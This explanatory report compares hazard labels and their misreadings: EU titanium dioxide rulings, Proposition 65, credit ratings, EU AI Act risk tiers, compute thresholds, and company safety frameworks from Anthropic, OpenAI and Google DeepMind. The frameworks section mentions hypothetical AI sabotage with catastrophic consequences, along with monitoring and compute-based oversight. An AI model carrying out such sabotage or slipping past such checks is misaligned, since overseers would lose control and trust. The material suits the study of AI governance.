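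### Titanium dioxide and the meaning of "intrinsic"

Unlike the glyphosate dispute, the European argument over titanium dioxide was partly about what counts as a hazard. In 2016, France proposed that the EU classify the pigment as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. ECHA's committee preferred the weaker category, "suspected", and the Commission adopted it in 2019 for powders in which at least 1% of the particles were 10 micrometres across or smaller.

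Officials knew that the danger from titanium dioxide depended on the circumstances. The General Court of the European Union's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022) reproduces a note that the Commission added to the official list, explaining that the hazard arises when people inhale so much fine dust that their lungs can't clear it properly. The Commission had decided that a danger that appears only in those conditions still counts as a hazard, so it had not confused hazard with risk.

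Manufacturers and users of the pigment challenged the classification, and the EU's General Court annulled it in November 2022, partly because of how ECHA's committee had assessed a key study of inhaled titanium dioxide. If the dose overloads the lungs, tumours may result from the clogging and be weak evidence about the pigment itself, so the committee had to estimate how much space the dust took up. It used the density of single particles, although the particles tend to form clumps, which are less dense. To use round numbers, if a single particle has a density of 4 milligrams per cubic millimetre and a clump has a density of 2, a milligram of clumped dust fills half a cubic millimetre instead of a quarter, twice the space the committee would have estimated.

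The other reason was that EU law allows this classification only for a substance with the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), the judges read the phrase literally, as the "properties which a substance has in and of itself". They found that the danger came only from particles of a certain size, in a certain form and in sufficient quantity.

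France and the Commission appealed, and lost in August 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025) reports that the higher court upheld the annulment on narrower grounds. It held that the General Court had overstepped by deciding for itself which density was right, but that ECHA's committee had failed to consider every relevant factor. Because that failure was enough to uphold the annulment, the higher court did not examine the General Court's definition of "intrinsic properties", and so has not endorsed it. Bailleux, a legal scholar, considers the meaning of the phrase a thorny question that the judgment left open.

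The definition is debatable. Size and quantity sound like matters of exposure, which a hazard classification is supposed to leave out, but Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the Court of Justice, argued that a hazard can come from a substance's particular form. The General Court's argument that other poorly soluble dusts have the same effect is stronger. If so, the hazard belongs to fine dust in general. Saracci argues that if an agent harms no one below a certain dose, it is a hazard only above that dose, so even a pure hazard assessment can't ignore quantity altogether.

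According to Morgan Lewis' *Court Holds Prop 65 TiO2 Warning Violates First Amendment* (2025), California listed the same pigment, titanium dioxide, in 2011 based on IARC's 2010 finding, but only as airborne, unbound particles small enough to breathe in. Private enforcers then used the listing against blusher and eyeshadow. From July 2021 until a ruling blocked the warnings, they issued more than 550 notices of violation and filed more than 100 lawsuits, almost all about cosmetics, according to Hogan Lovells' *In major win for cosmetics industry*.

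### Why officials choose hazard triggers

The main argument for a hazard trigger is speed. A risk assessment needs a dose–response curve and exposure data, and for many chemicals nobody has either. Phipps and colleagues describe Proposition 65 as an answer to "seemingly endless regulatory debates" in which a chemical stayed on the market while experts argued. Listing a chemical ended the debate and required the company, which was best placed to find out whether its use of the chemical was safe, to show that it was.

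A trigger is also hard to dispute. A company can dispute every step of a risk estimate, such as the choice of model or the assumed diet, and each dispute takes time. It has much less to argue about when the only question is whether a chemical is in a given IARC group. Computing-power thresholds for AI models are similarly attractive because a regulator can check a number before anyone knows what harm a model might do.

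Saracci adds that doing nothing is also a decision. He thinks a hazard finding should state whether better studies are feasible, because officials can reasonably wait for evidence that is on its way. They gain nothing by waiting if a trial would be unethical and no suitable group exists to observe.

Phipps and colleagues argue that because the warning doesn't show the size of the risk, it may lead people away from a food with a tiny amount of a listed chemical and towards one high in saturated fat, which needs no warning and may be worse for them. Companies can make similar swaps. Steptoe describes how makers of receipt paper replaced bisphenol A with bisphenol S, which OEHHA later listed too.

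Proposition 65's listing trigger is hard to dispute, which also makes listings hard to correct. OEHHA could not use its own reassuring reviews to keep glyphosate off the list. Listing did not end the debate, either. In 1989, Phipps and colleagues counted only seven lawsuits under the law. Private enforcers have since filed tens of thousands of notices, and companies that could not contest a listing on scientific grounds have challenged the warnings in court as violations of free speech. These challenges have now removed warnings for at least some uses of four chemicals.

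A false alarm does little harm when a hazard category requires a company to test a product or report an exposure, and the requirement produces the missing data. The harm is much greater when the category leads to a ban or a cancer warning, because the rule then treats a finding about evidence as if it settled the size of the risk.

### Credit ratings as a legal safety line

Financial regulators made a similar choice with credit ratings. In 1909, the American publisher John Moody began to grade railway bonds with letters so that investors could compare them. Rating agencies have long described their ratings as opinions about relative creditworthiness. A triple-A bond should be safer than a single-A bond, but the agencies don't promise a particular default rate for either.

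Regulators needed a cutoff, however, and credit ratings already existed. In 1936, US bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, and rules that used ratings for money market funds and other investors followed. Under a 2001 rule, a US bank needed only a fifth as much capital against a mortgage-backed security rated AA as against one rated BBB. By then regulators were using ratings to set how much loss a bank had to be ready to absorb, which requires an estimate of how likely the loss is.

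A ranking can be accurate and still fail at that job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 top-rated bonds and 10 in 1,000 middle-rated ones default in a normal year, and that 20 and 100 in 1,000 default in a slump. The order hasn't changed, so the rating agency has ranked the bonds correctly. But a bank that set aside money for one default per thousand top-rated bonds now faces twenty.

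Credit ratings did worse on mortgage securities, because many were also wrong as rankings of risk. Banks wanted high ratings for the legal treatment that came with them, and sellers, who paid the rating agencies, built securities to earn them. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

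The regulators of 1975 probably understood the ratings they were adopting, since they wanted a quick outside measure and had none of their own. The mistake grew as the rules multiplied and banks, supervisors and investors came to treat triple-A as a statement that loss was very unlikely. A reused category can come to be misread even when its wording stays the same.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required every federal agency to find where its rules relied on credit ratings and substitute its own standard. In 2012, bank regulators replaced the letter ratings with a rule that a bank may buy a bond if the issuer has an adequate capacity to repay it, meaning that the risk of default is low. Banks had always needed to assess that risk, but a small bank finds this much harder than looking up a rating. Ratings remain common in private contracts, and international banking standards still allow regulators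 to use them.

### What officials themselves understand

These cases show what officials did, but their motives have to be inferred. Direct tests would be better evidence, but they seem to be rare. No published experiment appears to have shown legislators or regulators an IARC group, a chemical classification or a tier in a law and asked them how likely harm was. Saracci's remark that even scientists confuse hazard and risk comes from his experience, not from a test.

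The nearest evidence comes from intelligence work and concerns words for probability. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for national estimates, recalled in a 1964 essay that a 1951 report had called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant about a 65% chance, but a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much less. When Kent asked the experienced colleagues who had debated and approved the wording together, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

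Court records show officials when they are best informed. In the glyphosate case, California's own attorney general stressed the difference between hazard and risk, and the judges explained it accurately, but lawyers and expert witnesses had spent years preparing them. A legislator voting on a bill may have only a summary from an aide or a lobby group, and nobody has measured what legislators take "probably carcinogenic" to mean.

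## What do legal risk tiers for AI mean, and how are they misread?

Lawmakers could write IARC's groups into statutes because the groups already existed. The EU had no ready-made list of AI hazards, so its lawmakers created their own categories in the AI Act, published in July 2024. The best known is "high-risk". A system usually enters that tier because of what its maker intends it to do, without anyone first having to measure how often it causes harm.

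### How a system gets its tier

The Act covers AI systems, broadly meaning software that works out from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, answers four questions to determine which rules apply.

1. *Does the Act ban this use?* Article 5 prohibits nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases.
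2. *Is it high-risk?* Article 6 has two routes into this tier. One covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must already check under EU product law. The other covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall under eight headings such as education, employment and law enforcement.
3. *Does an exemption apply?* Under Article 6(3), a provider can take an Annex III system out of the tier if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, looks for patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people, by using personal data to evaluate or predict something about them, never qualifies.
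4. *Does it have transparency duties?* Article 50 requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, for example, and to mark AI-generated content. A system can have these duties whether or not it is high-risk.

If the answers to questions 1, 2 and 4 are all no, these rules impose no duties for the system, and the Act only encourages its provider to follow voluntary codes. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules.

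### A CV-screening tool, step by step

Some recruitment software compares applicants' CVs with a job description, scores them and shows a recruiter the top five. It falls into the high-risk tier by the second route, because Annex III lists AI intended for recruiting or selecting people. The first route doesn't apply because the software is not part of a regulated product. Using it this way is not banned, though a version that also claimed to read applicants' emotions in video interviews would probably fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work.

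The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) rule out an exemption from the high-risk tier for tools that rank candidates, because a ranking influences who gets the job. This tool would be excluded anyway because it profiles applicants. It stays in the tier even though the recruiter can overrule the ranking, because human review doesn't change what the tool is for. If the software also chats with applicants, the provider has transparency duties as well as high-risk ones, and has to tell applicants that they are talking to a machine.

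Small changes in purpose lead to different results. All of these examples come from the draft guidelines.

| Tool | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and ranks applicants for a recruiter | High-risk | The ranking influences who is hired |
| Organises information from CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | It has no material effect on selection |
| Checks an applicant's professional accreditation against an official register | Exempt | It only confirms a fact |
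| Suggests changes to an applicant's own CV | Outside the high-risk list | The applicant controls it, outside the hiring process |
| Ranks vacancies for a jobseeker who runs the tool | Outside the high-risk list | Only the jobseeker sees the results |
| Matches jobseekers and vacancies for an employment agency | High-risk | It affects which jobs people hear about |

The last two tools could run on nearly identical software, but they are in different tiers because an agency's staff control one and the jobseeker controls the other.

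The European Commission determines a provider's intended uses for an AI system from its instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documents. If a company presents its assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. Excluding a use in the terms of service doesn't help if the advertising promotes it. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a CV-ranking tool can take on the provider's duties, even though the underlying model is the same.

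The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that a final version was due by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

### What "high-risk" establishes

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. But the provider doesn't need to estimate either one to classify a system. The provider assigns the tier before the product goes on sale, when there may be no record of harm to examine.

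Lawmakers did judge risk when they drew up the list. The European Commission says recruitment is on it because hiring decisions shape people's careers and livelihoods, and because employers have more information and power than applicants. Those are good reasons to expect mistakes to matter, but they don't show how often a particular tool makes them. A carefully tested CV ranker and a poorly tested one therefore share a tier, much as washing-up liquid and drain cleaner can share a corrosion symbol.

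The exemption doesn't measure risk either. A system that meets one of the four conditions may leave the tier even though the Commission acknowledges that some risks might remain. There is "no separate or independent assessment" of whether the system poses a significant risk. The provider assesses its own system, documents its reasoning and registers the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can check the classification afterwards and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

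Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable training data, keep records, write clear instructions, and design for human oversight, accuracy and security. For recruitment tools and most other Annex III uses, the provider checks its own compliance and adds the CE mark to declare that the system complies. A CV ranker could therefore be "high-risk" and carry an official-looking mark even if no outside body has tested it.

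People may think that a high-risk system is illegal, which the Commission expressly denies in its draft guidelines. Or they may make the opposite mistake and assume that a system classified under the Act must be lawful. The Commission denies this too, because data protection and other laws still apply and may forbid the use.

One example in the guidelines uses "high risk" in two senses. A background-check tool sorts job applicants into "low", "medium" and "high risk", and the tool is itself a high-risk system. An applicant's rating is a prediction about that person, which might be wrong and might lose them the job, while the tool's classification means that certain legal duties apply.

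### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk systems have not started yet because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
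| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026, but 2 December 2026 for marking the output of some systems already on sale |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

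The last two were originally set for August 2026 and August 2027 but were delayed, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

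For now, a CV ranker can be legally high-risk even though its provider has none of the duties that come with that label. A jobseeker who learns that an employer uses a "high-risk" system may be wrong to assume that it is unusually dangerous or that its provider already has to follow special rules. Anti-discrimination and data protection laws already apply, however.

Even after December 2027, some systems won't have to meet the duties of their tier. The Act largely exempts systems that were on the market before a cutoff date unless their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Two similar CV rankers could therefore be in the same tier but have different obligations because one went on sale earlier.

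### Does the pyramid misstate the law?

Most introductions to the Act show a pyramid. The European Commission's guide has one with four layers, labeled unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk, and states that the Act "defines 4 levels of risk". The European Parliament's research service labels the third layer "transparency risks" and the bottom one "minimal-to-no risk (not regulated)". A 2026 study by lawyers and computer scientists mapped 48 AI systems onto the Act and counted only three levels.

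The Act's articles don't define a level called "limited risk" or "minimal risk". The third layer of the pyramid represents duties to inform people, which can also apply to high-risk systems. The CV ranker that chats with applicants therefore belongs on two layers, although the pyramid suggests that each system sits on only one. The pyramid also suggests that danger increases steadily towards the top, but no one has measured how dangerous the systems on one layer are compared with those on another.

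The bottom layer is the most misleading because it contains everything that lawmakers did not list. Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk tier if it poses little risk, but no rule automatically moves an unlisted system into that tier if it poses a high risk. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but until it does, a dangerous new use would be in the layer marked "minimal or no risk". Anyone who took that official name literally would wrongly infer that the use was safe because it was not listed.

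The European Commission's own summary of the top risk tier is inaccurate. According to the summary, the Act bans every AI system that clearly threatens people's safety, livelihoods or rights. The Act bans only the practices listed in Article 5, so a system that threatened people's livelihoods in some other way would remain legal under it. The summary is a simplification for the public, who are the least likely to check it against the law.

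The study that mapped the 48 systems, *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, 2026), cites several legal scholars who argue that lists of uses are poorly suited to judging concrete applications, because one entry can cover both a harmless product and a harmful one. Martin Ebers, whom the study cites, argued in *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence* (2024) that important parts of the Act don't follow a genuinely risk-based approach, though he thought good implementation could fix this. Gustavo Gil Gasiola, a co-author of the 2026 study, has proposed representing the Act as a diagram of yes-or-no questions, which matches how a provider classifies a system and doesn't imply a scale of danger.

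The pyramid still has some value because it shows quickly, and better than a decision diagram, that the Act treats uses differently and leaves most of them alone. Renaming its layers "banned", "special duties", "duty to inform" and "no special duties" would keep the picture and remove much of the problem.

### "Systemic risk" and training computation

General-purpose models have their own tier. The Act classifies a model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Systemic risk is the risk of serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society that could spread widely through products built on the model.

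The label "a model with systemic risk" mainly means that a model is among the most capable available, so it is closer to a ranking than to an estimate of how likely the model is to cause harm. A newspaper reader could easily take it to mean that experts have found the model to be a threat to society.

Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) calculations. The provider must notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, for example because it has very many users. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

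Computation is as easy to check as membership of an IARC group, but it is a loose proxy for capability because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year (an invented rate), matching a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take 3 × 10²⁵ in 2025, 10²⁵ in 2026 and about 3 × 10²⁴ in 2027, which is well below the EU's threshold.

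Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders had usually overestimated how many operations it used, and that better algorithms had contributed more than computation to recent gains. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted the next day on the forum LessWrong, reports that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive feedback.

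California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and South Korea uses the same number as a criterion for its safety duties for the most powerful systems. According to Anthropic's figures, a model can be among the best in the world and still fall below that threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it probably still covers many of these models, but the Commission will have to keep adjusting it if the trend continues.

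The LessWrong post concludes, more bleakly, that international agreements built on monitoring large computing clusters may not work. In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have exceeded 10²⁶. Kaplan still called computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His statement weakens the inference that a model below a threshold must be weak, but it doesn't show that computation is irrelevant.

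Other measures have gaps too. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, when models learn much of what they can do in science and programming. A limit on loss could therefore miss a model that became dangerous at that stage.

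### "High-impact" and "Super Intelligence"

The main category regulated under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is "high-impact" AI. It covers systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including hiring and loan decisions. Software that ranks CVs would therefore probably be high-risk under the EU AI Act and high-impact under the Korean law, for much the same reason.

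The Korean term, "high-impact", describes the category better than the European "high-risk". "Impact" refers to how much is at stake, while "risk" also covers how likely harm is, which neither law estimates. The Korean term might make readers less likely to mistake the label for the odds of harm, though they may treat the two words as synonyms. "Impact" can also sound like praise, as in "high-impact research", so a company could more comfortably use the Korean label in an advertisement than the European one.

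The same or similar terms also mean different things in different places. "High-impact" in Korea describes uses, whereas "high-impact capabilities" in the EU's rules describes the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, used "high-risk" for any system that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a broader test than the EU's list. Lima and colleagues point out that the meaning of risk differs among laws that are all presented as risk-based. Someone who learns a label's meaning in one country may therefore misread it in another.

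A US executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but left the legal definition unchanged, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, but under the order an agency could use the term for software that sorts its mail.

The legal category has stayed the same but now has a much grander name, whereas credit ratings kept the same letters while regulators used them for more purposes. A reader who sees that an agency has adopted Super Intelligence may think that the technology has become far more powerful or dangerous, though the purchase could be ordinary. The name also covers every system, so it doesn't distinguish risky uses from trivial ones.

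### Do people rank AI systems as the Act does?

If the public already judged AI systems much as the Act does, the names of the tiers would matter less. Lima and colleagues tested how closely public judgments match the Act's. They report 1,421 participants and analyzed 1,413 responses from Germany, France, Spain and the United States. They listed 48 systems, and two of the researchers with legal training used the Act to sort them. Ten would be banned, 26 were high-risk and 12 were neither, a group the team called minimal risk.

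Participants first read the Act's definition of risk and had to show that they understood it. Each then read neutral, one-sentence descriptions of four randomly chosen systems, such as one intended "to summarize books" or "to grade students' written exams". They rated each system's risk to 13 rights and values, including health, equality, democracy and the environment, from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme). They also chose whether the system should be banned, regulated in some way or left unregulated.

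People rated the risk as moderate in almost every case, with averages across all the systems ranging from 2.57 for the environment to 3.76 for the protection of personal data. The researchers had expected people who agreed with the Act to rate banned systems at around 6, high-risk ones between 3 and 5, and minimal-risk ones between 0 and 2. But even the gap between banned and minimal-risk systems was less than one point for every right and value.

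The table shows the differences for six of the 13. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Risk to | High-risk compared with minimal | Banned compared with high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Health | +0.33 | −0.02* |
| Equality | +0.45 | +0.20* |
| Liberty | +0.40 | +0.27 |
| Freedom of expression | +0.14* | +0.27 |
| Democracy | +0.23* | +0.27 |
| Intellectual property | −0.03* | +0.17* |

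Participants gave banned systems significantly higher ratings than high-risk ones only for liberty, freedom of expression and democracy. They rated high-risk systems higher than minimal-risk ones on nine of the 13 items, so they made some of the Act's distinctions, but only weakly.

Most participants wanted every system regulated, including the minimal-risk ones, and few wanted bans. Even for two of the prohibited systems that met the most opposition, only about one participant in four chose a ban. Participants also rated the Act's requirements, such as good training data and human oversight, about equally important across risk tiers. Answers were similar across the four countries.

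The study measures a mismatch between the law's categories and public judgement. It can't show how people read the names of the tiers, because nobody in the study saw them. Someone who thinks that a book summariser poses moderate risk hasn't misread "minimal risk". To detect a misreading, researchers would have to describe the same system with and without its tier and ask people how likely it was to cause harm.

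The design may also have made the systems seem more alike than people think they are. Participants had to rate odd things, such as a book summariser's threat to a fair trial or to the environment, and those who didn't know what to answer may well have picked the middle of the scale. The researchers acknowledge that people may have imagined different versions of each system and had trouble telling the 13 abstract rights apart. They also described the banned systems neutrally to avoid steering the answers. The Act bans some of these practices only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so participants judged milder versions than lawmakers had in mind.

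Still, the preference for regulating everything matches earlier evidence. In the European Commission's 2020 consultation on its plans, 55% of businesses agreed that only high-risk AI should face compulsory requirements, compared with 39% of the 406 citizens who chose to take part. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may want a minimum standard for all AI, like the one EU data protection law sets for all use of personal data. If so, people who hear that a system is "minimal risk" may be surprised that this also means almost no duties.

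An Austrian study by Hanna Kröll, Stefan Thalmann and colleagues found that people disagreed with the legal risk tiers in both directions, according to the University of Graz. In its survey of a representative sample, many respondents thought the strict rules for systems that detect fatigue in lorry drivers were excessive, because they cared most about road safety. But they were uneasy about customer-service chatbots, which the law regulates lightly, because they feared manipulation, false information and misuse of their data.

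Thalmann concluded that the Act's categories are "opaque and difficult to understand for most people". His two examples don't quite prove that, because a person could understand the categories and still disagree with them. The lorry example does show how opaque the law can be, though perhaps not in the way he meant, because few people could work out from the word "high-risk" how a fatigue detector would qualify. The Act's recitals exclude detection of drivers' fatigue from emotion recognition, so the detector would have to enter the high-risk tier some other way, for example as a tool for monitoring employees.

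The Graz team also found that extra safeguards hardly reassured people who already saw AI as very risky, so explaining the duties behind a label may not calm them. Thalmann recommends easy-to-understand labels and better digital skills, since respondents familiar with technology were better at judging the risks.

### Who has heard of the Act, and who reads it wrongly

Many Europeans have never heard of the law that sets the risk tiers. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* reports a Forsa survey of 1,001 people, in which 68% also had little or no confidence that governments would limit AI's harms through regulation. The survey probably dates from late 2024, before any of the Act's duties had started, so awareness may have grown since. The TÜV Association commissioned it and used the results to call for faster implementation, which could benefit the association's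 members, who inspect and certify products.

People who don't know that "high-risk" is a legal term for a list of uses will give it its everyday meaning.

Companies have a strong incentive to learn what "high-risk" legally means. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes that many organisations have looked to the Article 6(3) exemption as a way to avoid the tier. They know that a "high-risk" label brings costs, but they may think the exemption is wider than it is. For example, the draft guidelines state that a provider can't make a system "low risk" simply by adding a human reviewer.

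Other firms may make the opposite mistake and assume that all AI in human resources is high-risk. An article on Mondaq corrects that belief, which suggests that its writer expected clients to hold it. The article doesn't show how many did. An employer who makes this mistake could avoid a harmless interview scheduler, or treat a CV ranker as no more sensitive than the scheduler because both seem to be high-risk.

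The register of exempt systems could also mislead buyers. The European Commission encourages employers to look up an exempt tool in the EU database before they buy it. The entry records the provider's own judgement that the tool qualifies for the exemption, so a customer who took it as official clearance would be mistaking registration for approval.

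## What do company safety levels and outside safety grades measure, and how are they misread?

EU authorities can overrule a provider that puts its CV-ranking software in the wrong risk tier. The companies that build the most capable AI models also sort those models into safety levels, but under policies they wrote themselves and can change. These levels mostly concern catastrophes, such as an AI system helping a novice make a biological weapon. Outside organisations grade the same companies and products on their own scales.

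### What triggers a safety level, and who decides

Anthropic introduced "AI Safety Level", or ASL, in 2023. The term first covered both models and the safeguards they needed, but in October 2024 the company narrowed it to safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, uses it only for current protections on existing models. ASL-3 protections include security measures against theft of the model and classifiers, which are AI models that screen prompts and answers and block dangerous ones.

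The policy sets out separately the four thresholds that call for stronger protection.

- An AI system could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- It could stand in for the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.
- It has enough access, trust and independence that it could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences later.
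- It could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including research on AI.

The sabotage threshold depends partly on how people use a system, so it partly accounts for exposure, which IARC's groups leave out. The research threshold depends on a precise definition of speed. Anthropic gives the example of a field where more computation and better algorithms normally make training nine times more effective each year. Doubling the rate of progress would mean making two years of those gains in one year, an 81-fold gain. Since July the policy has also specified that the threshold isn't crossed if overall progress is steady, even if it would be far slower without AI. Someone who hears that a model is below this threshold could wrongly conclude that AI is doing little to speed up AI research.

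Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, make the final decision. They then report it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The policy requires outside review of the company's risk reports only in some circumstances, though Anthropic wants to make it routine.

OpenAI has two capability levels, which it applies separately to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" as one that could open unprecedented routes. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, the company may not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory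 Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* lists version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, as the latest. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. The new version also has "Tracked Capability Levels" for some kinds of risk. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the tracked levels an improvement but finds the governance section thin. It adds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

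| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Names of levels | ASL-2, ASL-3 | High, Critical | Tracked, Critical |
| What the name describes | Safeguards in place | Capability | Capability |
| What it leads to | Separate thresholds determine when to strengthen safeguards | Safeguards before release, or during development if Critical | Assessment and plans to reduce the risk |
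| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on an internal group's advice | The company |

"Critical" means different things at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's ASL-3 isn't a capability level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. California requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them set the thresholds. Its legislators therefore avoided copying one company's categories into law, but the resulting levels can't be compared across companies.

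### Which levels the newest models have reached

Anthropic released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews AI companies' safety documents, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 has not reached the second biology threshold, which concerns new weapons. ASL-3 protections address the first threshold, which concerns known weapons.

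That decision took considerable judgement. Teams of experts had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in that time without it. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz thinks the decision was right but complains that nobody knows what score would have crossed the threshold. He thinks these assessments are "ultimately" made on "vibes", though they usually lead to good decisions.

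He disagrees with Anthropic about the research threshold. Days earlier METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. That figure alone can't settle the question, because it is a comparison with what researchers could do without AI, while Anthropic's definition uses the overall rate of progress. In February 2026, Anthropic had already written on its policy page that confidently ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was becoming harder and needed more subjective judgement than the company would like (Anthropic, 2026).

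In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached Critical, its highest level, in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing.

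The August announcement was a preliminary judgement about a model still in development, so it doesn't establish the level of the Astra models that OpenAI later released. A reader could easily mistake "cannot rule out Critical" for "is Critical". Journalists and informed readers had faced the same problem a year earlier.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed them. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for ASL-3, and establishing whether it had would take a long time, so the company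 applied the protections as a precaution. It reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under ASL-2.

OpenAI did much the same on 17 July with ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI says it decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. It defines High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it had no definitive evidence that the model could do so. OpenAI used almost the same words for one of its GPT-5 models soon afterwards.

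A hazard category usually rises when the evidence of harm gets stronger, as when IARC moves an agent to a higher group. In these decisions, Anthropic and OpenAI moved to a higher level when the evidence that their models fell short of it got weaker. This rule is sensible when the harm would be irreversible, since a company that waited for proof might not have it until an attack happened. NTI, which works to prevent nuclear and biological attacks, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting "even without definitive evidence of risk". But the level by itself doesn't show that a model has the capability the level names.

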